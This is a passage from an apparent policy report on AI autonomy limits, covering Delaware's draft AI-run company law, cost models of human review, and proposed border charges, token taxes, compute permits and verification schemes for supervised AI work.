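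In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they gave Brussels more time without fixing the problem. If she is right, companies will make the same complaints as December 2027 approaches, and the Commission has already shown that it will move a deadline.

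The delay is also poorly targeted as a remedy for lost competitiveness. Unlike free permits, it does not single out industries that face foreign rivals. It covers every use in Annex III, even the assessment of asylum claims, where public offices have no foreign competitors. Delaying the rules for that use makes asylum applicants wait longer for protection from bad automated decisions, and within European industry it benefits only the companies that sell the software.

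Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to compete with one another, while companies try to influence those rules in their own favour. Differences between national rules let companies exploit the laxest ones but also make it expensive to operate across borders. Lancieri et al. expect this tension to encourage agreements among small groups of countries with similar interests, and rivalry over AI to hinder them.

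Rules for companies that rent out computing power could create the same problem. If one country alone required its data centres to identify their customers and monitor risky uses, customers who objected could rent computing power abroad. This seems plausible because a rental contract is easier to move than a steel mill. But this argument is based on incentives, and Lancieri relies on historical examples from fields such as privacy law and cloud computing, so neither measures how many customers would leave.

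### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Some governments may try to attract the autonomous business that others restrict. Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Taxes and fees from these businesses provide about a third of the state's revenue, according to the local news organisation Spotlight Delaware.

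A Delaware state committee on AI has drafted a bill that would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. An AIC could sign contracts, own property and be a party to lawsuits, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The bill would therefore permit what a limit on AI autonomy forbids.

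Each AIC would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company. At first AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected businesses operate under relaxed rules. Only an organisation could apply, so an entrepreneur acting alone would first have to set up an ordinary company. The applicant would have to name a human contact and be able to shut the agent down, but nobody would have to approve the agent's decisions.

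The draft gives an AIC's owner two advantages. The owner would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts, as long as the owner gave it enough capital and did not use it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. The owner could also ask to be exempt from any Delaware law, regulation or licence, although the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, told Spotlight Delaware that the committee would learn which exemptions companies wanted when they applied.

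The programme would also have substantial limits. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply, each test could last at most 24 months, and the whole programme would end after 30. The definitions seem to let AICs deal only with companies and other organisations during the trial, not individual consumers. The state could keep many of the records secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from the results.

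Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. On 26 October, James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

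Supporters defend the plan with a version of the leakage argument. They include Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that if the United States does not provide a well-supervised home for autonomous businesses, the activity "will migrate offshore" and out of reach of the courts. European steelmakers made a similar case for free permits, also using the threat that business would leave to argue for a looser rule.

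Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no evidence that autonomous businesses are leaving or would leave. Both also have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial, and she told a state meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". State senator Stephanie Hansen, another supporter, said in a statement published by Delaware News that the trial would put "Delaware ahead of other states". The argument may still be right, because an autonomous business with a registered owner, a minimum amount of capital and a log of its actions is easier to sue than an anonymous one run from a server abroad.

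A state can attract a company's registration without attracting its work. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent named Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. If its owner turned the shop into a Delaware AIC, it would stay in San Francisco, and Delaware could exempt it only from Delaware's rules. Once California's act takes effect, Luna could still hire a shop assistant on its own but could not dismiss one on its own.

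One clause of the plan would let the committee make agreements with other American states and foreign regulators, so that an AIC approved in Delaware could operate in those jurisdictions and businesses approved there could operate in Delaware. If enough governments agreed, permission for autonomous companies could spread much as the EU hopes its restrictions will.

Delaware's draft shows that a government will compete for autonomous business, but no AIC exists yet, so it is unknown how much business the draft would attract. No one has measured leakage from California's act or the AI Act's high-risk duties, because neither has taken effect. The GDPR studies are the nearest substitute, but they measure apps and investment rather than the movement of autonomous work.

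### How large the cost advantage might be

The pressure on firms to avoid a limit depends on how much money they would save by letting AI work alone, which depends on how often AI does the work well. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

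The index does not put a price on human review, so the following example uses illustrative costs. A freelancer charges $200 for a job, an AI agent costs $10 and a reviewer costs $50. If the reviewer finds that the agent has failed, the freelancer does the job again for $200. If nobody reviews the work, the client discovers the failure later and loses $300, which includes the cost of the delay. For an agent with success rate p, the expected costs are

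AI with review = 10 + 50 + (1 − p) × 200

AI without review = 10 + (1 − p) × 300

| Success rate | Freelancer alone | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $200 | $255 | $303 |
| 41.3% | $200 | $177 | $186 |
| 90% | $200 | $80 | $40 |

At its October 2025 success rate, nobody would use the agent for this job. At the November 2026 rate, the client would choose to pay for review anyway, so a law requiring it would add no cost. Skipping the review becomes cheaper only when the agent succeeds more than half the time. At 90%, a firm that must review its work has twice the costs of a foreign firm that doesn't have to. The competitive disadvantage from a limit on AI autonomy could therefore be small when legislators pass it and grow quickly afterwards, even if the law didn't change.

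The average also covers tasks with different success rates. An agent that completes 41.3% of varied freelance projects may complete nearly all routine bookkeeping correctly, so a limit that covers both kinds of work would already be expensive for bookkeepers.

The calculation changes if mistakes also harm people other than the client. Suppose a failed job costs the client only $100 and the public bears the rest of the loss. At a success rate of 41.3%, unreviewed work then costs the client about $69, while reviewed work costs $177. A foreign firm that skips the review can charge much less, even though its agent fails more often than it succeeds. Legislators have the strongest reason to require human review for this kind of work, and firms also have the most to gain from avoiding the requirement there.

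## Border measures proposed for AI, and whether they would protect restrained industries

Nobody seems to have proposed an exact equivalent of CBAM for limits on AI autonomy. The nearest measures, some already law and others only proposed, set conditions for selling AI output in a market, ban certain imports, tax the use of AI or ration the computing behind it. A hypothetical CBAM-style charge makes it easier to judge how much these measures would protect restrained industries.

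### A matching charge on contract review

Suppose an AI agent can review a commercial contract for $5. One country requires a lawyer to approve every review, which takes half an hour and adds $40, so firms there charge $45. A firm in Singapore faces no such rule and charges $5. A border charge that matched the home firms' extra cost would be $40 a review, or 800% of the import's price. In the steel example from earlier sections, the charge was $120 on steel that cost $640, or about 19%. The percentage is much higher for contract review because the lawyer's approval makes up almost nine tenths of the cost of a supervised review, while carbon is a modest part of the cost of steel.

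Suppose also that businesses in the country would buy 100,000 reviews a year at $5 but only 40,000 at $45, and that they choose a home firm when prices are equal.

| | Limit alone | Limit with a $40 import charge |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a home review | $45 | $45 |
| Price of an imported review | $5 | $45 |
| Reviews bought | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Reviews sold by home firms | 0 | 40,000 |
| Home firms' price abroad, against rivals' | $45 against $5 | $45 against $5 |

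With the charge, the restrained industry regains the whole home market, but that market is now less than half as large. Buyers pay $1.6 million more for the 40,000 reviews they still want. They also give up 60,000 reviews, and if those were worth $25 each to them on average, they lose another $1.2 million. The government collects nothing, because nobody imports. The people who sign the 60,000 unreviewed contracts may be worse protected than they would have been with an unsupervised review.

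The border charge does nothing for exporters, who would need a $40 rebate on a $45 service to compete abroad. Applying the limit only to work for domestic clients would be simpler, and would let home firms sell unsupervised reviews abroad for $5, as their competitors do. Exempting exported steel in the same way would leave mills with no reason to clean up that part of their production, and the emissions would also harm people at home, whereas a careless review for a client in Jakarta mostly harms that client.

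The incentive to cheat is also much larger than for steel. A mill that emits 2.4 tonnes per tonne of steel but reports 2 saves $20, or 3% of the price. The Singapore firm saves $40 on a $5 service if it falsely claims that a lawyer approved the work. If auditors catch one false claim in 20, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $800, or 160 times what the firm charges, to make lying unprofitable.

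Collecting the charge from the buyer, as Hebous and colleagues describe for VAT on business services, would not prevent false claims that AI work was supervised. Most businesses gain little by hiding a purchase from the tax office, because they can deduct the VAT. A protective charge would protect no one if buyers could deduct it, so it would have to be non-deductible, and the buyer and seller would then both profit from calling the work supervised.

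The charge would also need a unit. A flat $40 would be the same for a two-page order form and a 200-page merger agreement. A percentage of the price would adjust for size, but the charge would shrink as AI became cheaper. If the price of an unsupervised review fell to $1, an 800% charge would be only $8, while the home lawyer still cost $40.

A more basic problem is that a border charge would sell foreign firms a permission that home firms cannot buy. An EU steelmaker may emit as much as it likes if it pays for permits, so a charge on imports gives foreign mills the same choice. A home law firm cannot pay to go without a lawyer's approval. If a foreign firm could, its clients would still get an unsupervised review. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, object to pricing certain harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because a price makes some amount of violation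 look acceptable. If a legislature requires human approval because it thinks unsupervised work is unsafe for clients, the consistent policy is to require approval for imports too.

### The same rule for every seller

The European Union has taken roughly that approach. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies outside the EU that develop or use AI systems if the output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes the kind of offshoring that a limit on AI autonomy might cause, in which a European company hires a foreign one for a task, the foreign company does it with an AI system that would count as high-risk, and only the output comes back. If a Munich employer sends personnel records to a Singapore firm that uses an AI system to score staff for promotion, the firm comes under the Act even though nobody sold or ran the system in Europe.

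The rule's stated purpose in the EU AI Act is to prevent circumvention and protect people in the EU, not to protect European firms from competition. The rule does, however, remove one advantage of doing the work abroad.

The rule's reach is not quite settled. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 is worded slightly but materially differently. If the Singapore firm scores staff for an Indonesian company, which passes the results to its German parent, the output is used in the EU even though the Singapore firm never intended it. Article 2 is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, so the article's broader wording may prevail. Foreign firms would then be responsible for uses they could not foresee.

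The Act would not change the contract example, because ordinary commercial contract review is not on its list of high-risk uses. But a legislature could pass a human-approval rule with the same reach. The Singapore firm would then have to hire lawyers to serve clients in the country, and a human would approve every review sold there, which a charge cannot guarantee.

Home firms could still lose business to foreign firms that pay lower wages. If a firm in Manila pays a lawyer $10 for the half-hour, it can obey the rule and charge $15. A market-access rule removes only the advantage of escaping the limit. Removing the wage advantage too would protect home lawyers from foreign lawyers, a purpose unrelated to AI.

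The EU AI Act has a stronger tool for general-purpose models in Article 93, which since August 2026 has let the Commission tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, says it prefers to start with technical talks. If a developer offers to reduce a risk during those talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

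This power depends on whether a model is dangerous, and a model can be safe enough to sell even if law firms use it without supervision. Using the power could also hurt European firms. If the Commission withdrew a model from the market, a Munich law firm would lose it, but a Singapore firm could keep using it and sell the finished reviews to Munich. Article 2 would prevent that only for high-risk uses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 put European developers at a similar disadvantage.

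### A ban on imports from uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.

The proposal borrows its design from aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The UN agency has no power to punish anyone, but few governments want their airlines shut out of the United States.

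The standards that Trager and colleagues sketch would require each country to license three things:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf. A country might also have to write the import ban into its own law to obtain a certificate. The ban would then apply automatically, so governments would not have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks the agreement, a job each would usually rather leave to others. Avoiding the ban would take political effort instead. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, others might follow and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse.

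The border measures proposed for AI are meant to protect public safety. Their proponents worry that a company building a careful system may lose to one that takes more risks, and that governments will weaken their rules to keep up, in a "race to the bottom". This is close to a leakage argument, but it concerns companies that develop AI rather than law firms or accountants that use it.

In the contract example, the ban would protect home firms either completely or not at all. If Singapore licensed its models and data centres properly, it would get its certificate, and its firms could keep selling unsupervised reviews for $5. If it did not, home firms would face no competition from Singapore, however carefully lawyers there checked the reviews. The organisation could add human approval to its standards, but countries would first have to agree on which tasks need it.

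Trager and colleagues cite the record of similar schemes as evidence that theirs could work. They point to countries' compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. Compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues concede that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The aviation precedent also depends on aircraft having to land somewhere, and a government can turn away a plane far more easily than a file. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

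### A tax on tokens

Governments can also tax foreign AI. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Developers bill their customers by the token. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10%, the developer pays the government 10 cents.

The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the servers are. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) similarly concludes, from a model of a whole economy, that a levy on the value of AI where people use it keeps raising the same revenue as computing moves offshore, while a levy on the computing itself does not. Faivre and Cen also think consumption is harder to relocate than data centres.

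Developers would have reason to understate their token counts, so Irwin and colleagues propose audits in three stages:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the developer's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. As a last resort, the developer has to show auditors how the model produced its output.

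The standard amount works somewhat like a default value under CBAM. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now auditors would need the intrusive third stage. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one, or use hidden reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers does not appear in a cloud company's records. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

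They want to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, and to give poorer countries a share of the income. They did not design the tax to shield firms from foreign competition, and it would do little for the contract reviewers. They would exempt business-to-business services, which covers most contract review. The tax is also the same whether or not a lawyer checks the output, so it does not narrow the $40 gap. Finally, the home country can tax a client who subscribes to an AI model, but when a client buys a finished review from the Singapore firm, the tokens are billed in Singapore, where the home country cannot tax them.

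If $1 of the $5 review pays for tokens, even a tax confined to unsupervised work would need a rate of 4,000% to close the gap.

Tokens are also hard to define for tax purposes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single token. Irwin and colleagues reply that rates could vary by model and language. That seems workable for raising revenue, where a 20% error in the count would hardly matter.

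### Permits for computing and conditions on chips

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) contains the proposal closest to emissions trading. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs, which produce the most powerful models. Developers would buy and trade permits to use shares of that computing power. Independent evaluators would adjust the number of permits each run needs according to its risk.

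Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units of computing and permits cost $1 million each. The developer with strong safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.7 and needs 70 permits. The other gets 1.5 and needs 150, so it would save money by matching its rival's safeguards if doing so cost less than $80 million. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. Christoph suggests using the auction revenue to develop auditing in countries that lack it, and he wants groups of countries to recognise one another's audits.

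Christoph's permit scheme could support a border charge, though he does not propose one. It would set a price per unit of computing, which limits on AI autonomy do not do, and cloud companies already record computing by the hour. A country with permits could charge a foreign developer for the computing used to train its model before letting the model into its market. This would protect domestic AI developers but not law firms, because a trained model needs no further permit, whether or not a lawyer checks its work.

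Christoph cautions that computing is not the same as harm. The computing used in training is also becoming a poorer measure of what a system can do. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations may match one trained with 10^26 if it makes many attempts at each problem or reasons for longer. A permit scheme based on training would then count only 1% of the computing it was meant to cover.

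Trager and colleagues would also restrict inputs by letting members export advanced chips only to certified countries. Members of existing export control agreements promise not to sell what another member has refused to sell, so a buyer cannot shop around for a willing exporter. A similar promise would be essential for chips.

When a large economy limits autonomous AI, the price of computing may fall abroad. Restricting the supply of chips there would counteract that fall, which a border charge cannot do. But it would hardly help the contract reviewers. If computing accounts for $1 of the $5 the Singapore firm charges, doubling the price of computing would raise the firm's price only to $6.

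Restricting inputs at home, by contrast, can drive computing away. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and they warn that such taxes give companies a reason to move computing elsewhere. Christoph's permits could have the same effect if only one country adopted them.

### Checking whether anyone supervised the work

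A matching charge would depend on whether a person checked a particular piece of work, which none of the four measures requires a regulator to determine. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and includes how companies use AI systems after training. For contract review, a regulator would have to establish both that an AI system did the work and that nobody competent approved it.

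Technology mainly helps with monitoring and controlling the AI system itself. Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. A second assessor independently rated seven of the methods and gave five the same rating as Ansari. But Ansari assumed that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the methods was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The methods are also less effective when people run models on their own computers.

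An import charge would seldom meet such ideal conditions. The company running the model would owe the charge, and it would be in another country, whose government might prefer that its exporters pay nothing. Even perfect records would show only which model ran and for how long, not whether a lawyer had read the contract.

Payroll records could catch crude fraud. A firm that claims to have supervised 100,000 reviews at half an hour each needs 50,000 hours of lawyers' time, or about 28 lawyers working full-time for a year, so it is lying if it employs only three. But a firm with 28 lawyers could list the same lawyers in claims to five different countries, unless the tax offices compare the claims.

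An inspector could also send the firm contracts with deliberate mistakes and count how many it catches. This is a fairer test of what clients care about, and it needs no access to the firm's computers. But a good enough AI system would pass it without a lawyer, so it measures the quality of the work, not whether a person supervised it. If a legislature requires human approval only because AI makes mistakes, it could instead set a maximum error rate for all sellers, which regulators could test the same way at home and abroad. That wouldn't be enough if the legislature wants a person to take responsibility for each decision, as with dismissals or sentencing.

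### Where each measure stops

The table applies five tests to the measures. The verdicts are inferences from how each one works.

| Test | Rule for all sellers | Certified imports | Token tax | Permits and chip conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it identify unsupervised work? | Only with good records from sellers | No, it depends on the country | No, it counts tokens | No, it counts computing or chips |
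| Does it credit similar foreign rules? | Yes, if sellers already comply at home | Yes, through certificates | No | Yes, through shared audits or certificates |
| Does it reach AI hidden in goods? | Probably not | On paper | Rarely | Only through higher costs |
| Does it help exporters? | No | In other member countries | No | Slightly |
| Does it limit harm that crosses borders without trade? | Hardly | Indirectly | No | Partly |

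Crediting foreign rules is easiest when every seller has to meet the same requirement. A Singapore law firm that already has a lawyer approve each review, for example, can use the same records to show compliance everywhere. Certifying a whole country is harder because someone has to judge whether its laws work in practice, but it is more useful to firms, since it spares each of them a separate audit.

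Making ordinary goods can involve a good deal of unsupervised AI work. A Vietnamese furniture maker may let AI agents choose suppliers, schedule shifts and write contracts, and none of this would be visible in the chairs it sells. Article 2 probably does not cover the chairs, because the factory used the AI output in Vietnam. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would cover them if the AI came from an uncertified country. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies each company that handles a piece of wood between the forest and the shop. But unlike wood, an AI service used over the internet does not physically pass from one company to the next, so the next buyer has nothing to inspect.

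A customs office could exclude goods in which AI saves little money, as the EU plans to exclude goods whose carbon cost is below 5%. This would exclude nearly all goods. For example, if the maker of a $20,000 machine saves $200 by using five unsupervised AI contract reviews per sale, the saving is only 1% of the price. Excluding most goods would be sensible, because the foreign maker's advantage is too small to affect trade much.

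Certification could help exporters if the standards required human approval. Other member countries would then also ban unsupervised reviews from outside the group, so a home firm could sell its supervised reviews there at a competitive price. In countries outside the group, its $45 reviews would still compete with unsupervised ones at $5.

Border measures are hardest to apply to harms that cross borders without trade. An AI agent that attacks a hospital from abroad is not an import, so there is no customer to charge and no seller to exclude. An import charge would therefore do nothing about such harms, although they are the ones for which relocation defeats the purpose of a limit. Withdrawing the underlying model from the European market would not stop attackers elsewhere from using it. Certification might persuade a foreign government to control such systems to keep its access to foreign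 markets. Chip restrictions act more directly, but Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing than training one, so these restrictions would do more to prevent dangerous new models than to stop people from misusing existing ones.

### The case for protecting restrained firms

A limit that ruins the firms that obey it is unlikely to last. Law firms that lose their clients to Singapore will ask the legislature to repeal the human-approval rule, and the lawyers who lose their jobs may join them. Border protection would give the same firms a reason to defend the rule. The carbon precedent supports this, since European governments have begun to withdraw free permits from heavy industry only now that a border charge can replace them. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because technical standards were missing, but the delay also followed companies' complaints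 about competitiveness, which suggests that industry will give little support to limits on AI without border protection.

Border measures can also reward countries that adopt similar limits. CBAM has already influenced thinking in the United States. In *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026) estimate that CBAM could cost American businesses hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They propose that the United States let its exporters pay a pollution fee at home instead, and that it spend the money on cleaner American manufacturing. But their fee would apply only to exports, and the EU recognises a foreign carbon price only if it also covers goods sold at home.

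The reward would work differently for AI. If Singapore's firms hired lawyers instead of paying a $40 charge, the money would go to wages in Singapore rather than to a foreign treasury. Singapore would gain, but its firms could get this benefit by supervising only the work they export, so the government would have no reason to pass a law covering everyone else. Certifying whole countries gives governments a better reason, as a carbon club's tariff does, because no firm can earn the certificate alone.

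The argument for protection is therefore most convincing when a group of countries acts together and the harm is serious enough to justify shutting others out. These conditions fit the dangerous models that concern Trager and colleagues much better than they fit contract review.

### The case against

A $40 charge on a $5 service would look like protectionism to the countries that pay it, with some justification, because it would keep out foreign reviews even if they were no worse than domestic ones. The United States has already threatened tariffs over digital taxes of 3% of revenue, so it would be very unlikely to accept a charge of 800%. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China could block even a token tax, and think that only a group of countries acting together could withstand the pressure. Political tolerance for border measures may be growing, though. Bloomberg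 Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) argues that the Trump administration's tariffs have made it easier for other governments to present measures such as CBAM as ordinary trade policy.

Customers at home pay most of the cost. In the example, they lose $2.8 million a year and go without 60,000 reviews. Small businesses would probably give up the most, because a large company can afford $45 to check a contract, while a café owner may go without. Wider taxes on AI could cost much more. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, long-run output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level when a tax shrinks the supply of AI. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a charge on one service would do far less damage, but it is a reason to be wary of extending such charges across the economy.

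Firms would also shape the rules to suit themselves. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to seek narrow definitions, exemptions and convenient ways of reporting, and they cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower tax rates. They add that firms can relabel a product or change it slightly so that it falls outside a legal definition of AI. A firm selling contract review might call its agent a "document search tool" and owe nothing. If regulators could not verify such descriptions, honest firms would pay the full charge and the least scrupulous importers would gain an advantage.

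The political durability that supporters want could become a fault. Carbon dioxide will still warm the climate in 2040, but by then an AI agent may review contracts far more accurately than the lawyer who has to approve its work. The rule would then add $40 to every review without making anyone safer. Firms and lawyers whose income depended on the border charge would have an incentive to insist that human approval was still essential. A government could limit this risk by giving the charge an expiry date and renewing it only if fresh evidence shows that human approval prevents harm.

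For most services, these objections seem to outweigh the case for a charge. A legislature that believes unsupervised contract review harms clients can apply the same rule to domestic firms and foreign sellers. If it does not believe this, it has little reason to restrict its own firms, let alone tax their foreign rivals.

### Paying restrained firms directly

A government could instead pay home firms $40 for each supervised review. The firms could then charge $5, as the Singapore firm does, and clients would keep buying 100,000 reviews a year. If home firms did all of them, the subsidy would cost taxpayers $4 million a year.

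| | Import charge | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to buyers | $2.8 million | None |
| Cost to taxpayers | None | $4 million |
| Supervised reviews | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cost per supervised review | $70 | $40 |

The subsidy costs more in total but less for each review that a lawyer checks, because it does not drive buyers away. This comparison ignores the economic cost of raising the taxes. With a subsidy, the government does not need to know how anyone abroad did the work. It still has to check that home firms supervise what they claim to, since they have the same $40 incentive to lie, but its inspectors can visit their offices and question their staff.

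Paying the subsidy on exports would be harder to justify, because taxpayers would be paying for human approval of work done for foreign clients. Exempting exported work from approval would cost nothing and make firms just as competitive. The exemption would be a bad idea only where the work could harm people other than the client, as with software that attackers could exploit anywhere.

Supporting better supervision may be more useful than paying for each review. If new software could pick out the doubtful clauses, a lawyer might need six minutes per review instead of 30. Approval would then cost $8, and home firms could charge $13. The remaining price gap might be small enough for clients to prefer a local firm they trust. Foreign firms might adopt the software too.

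Subsidies are politically vulnerable because legislators have to fund them every year, while the cost of a border charge is hidden in the prices customers pay. A payment for each review also ties lawyers' income to the old method, so they might resist software that made most of their time unnecessary. A fixed sum that declined over several years would avoid this, because a firm that found a cheaper way to supervise its AI would keep the savings.
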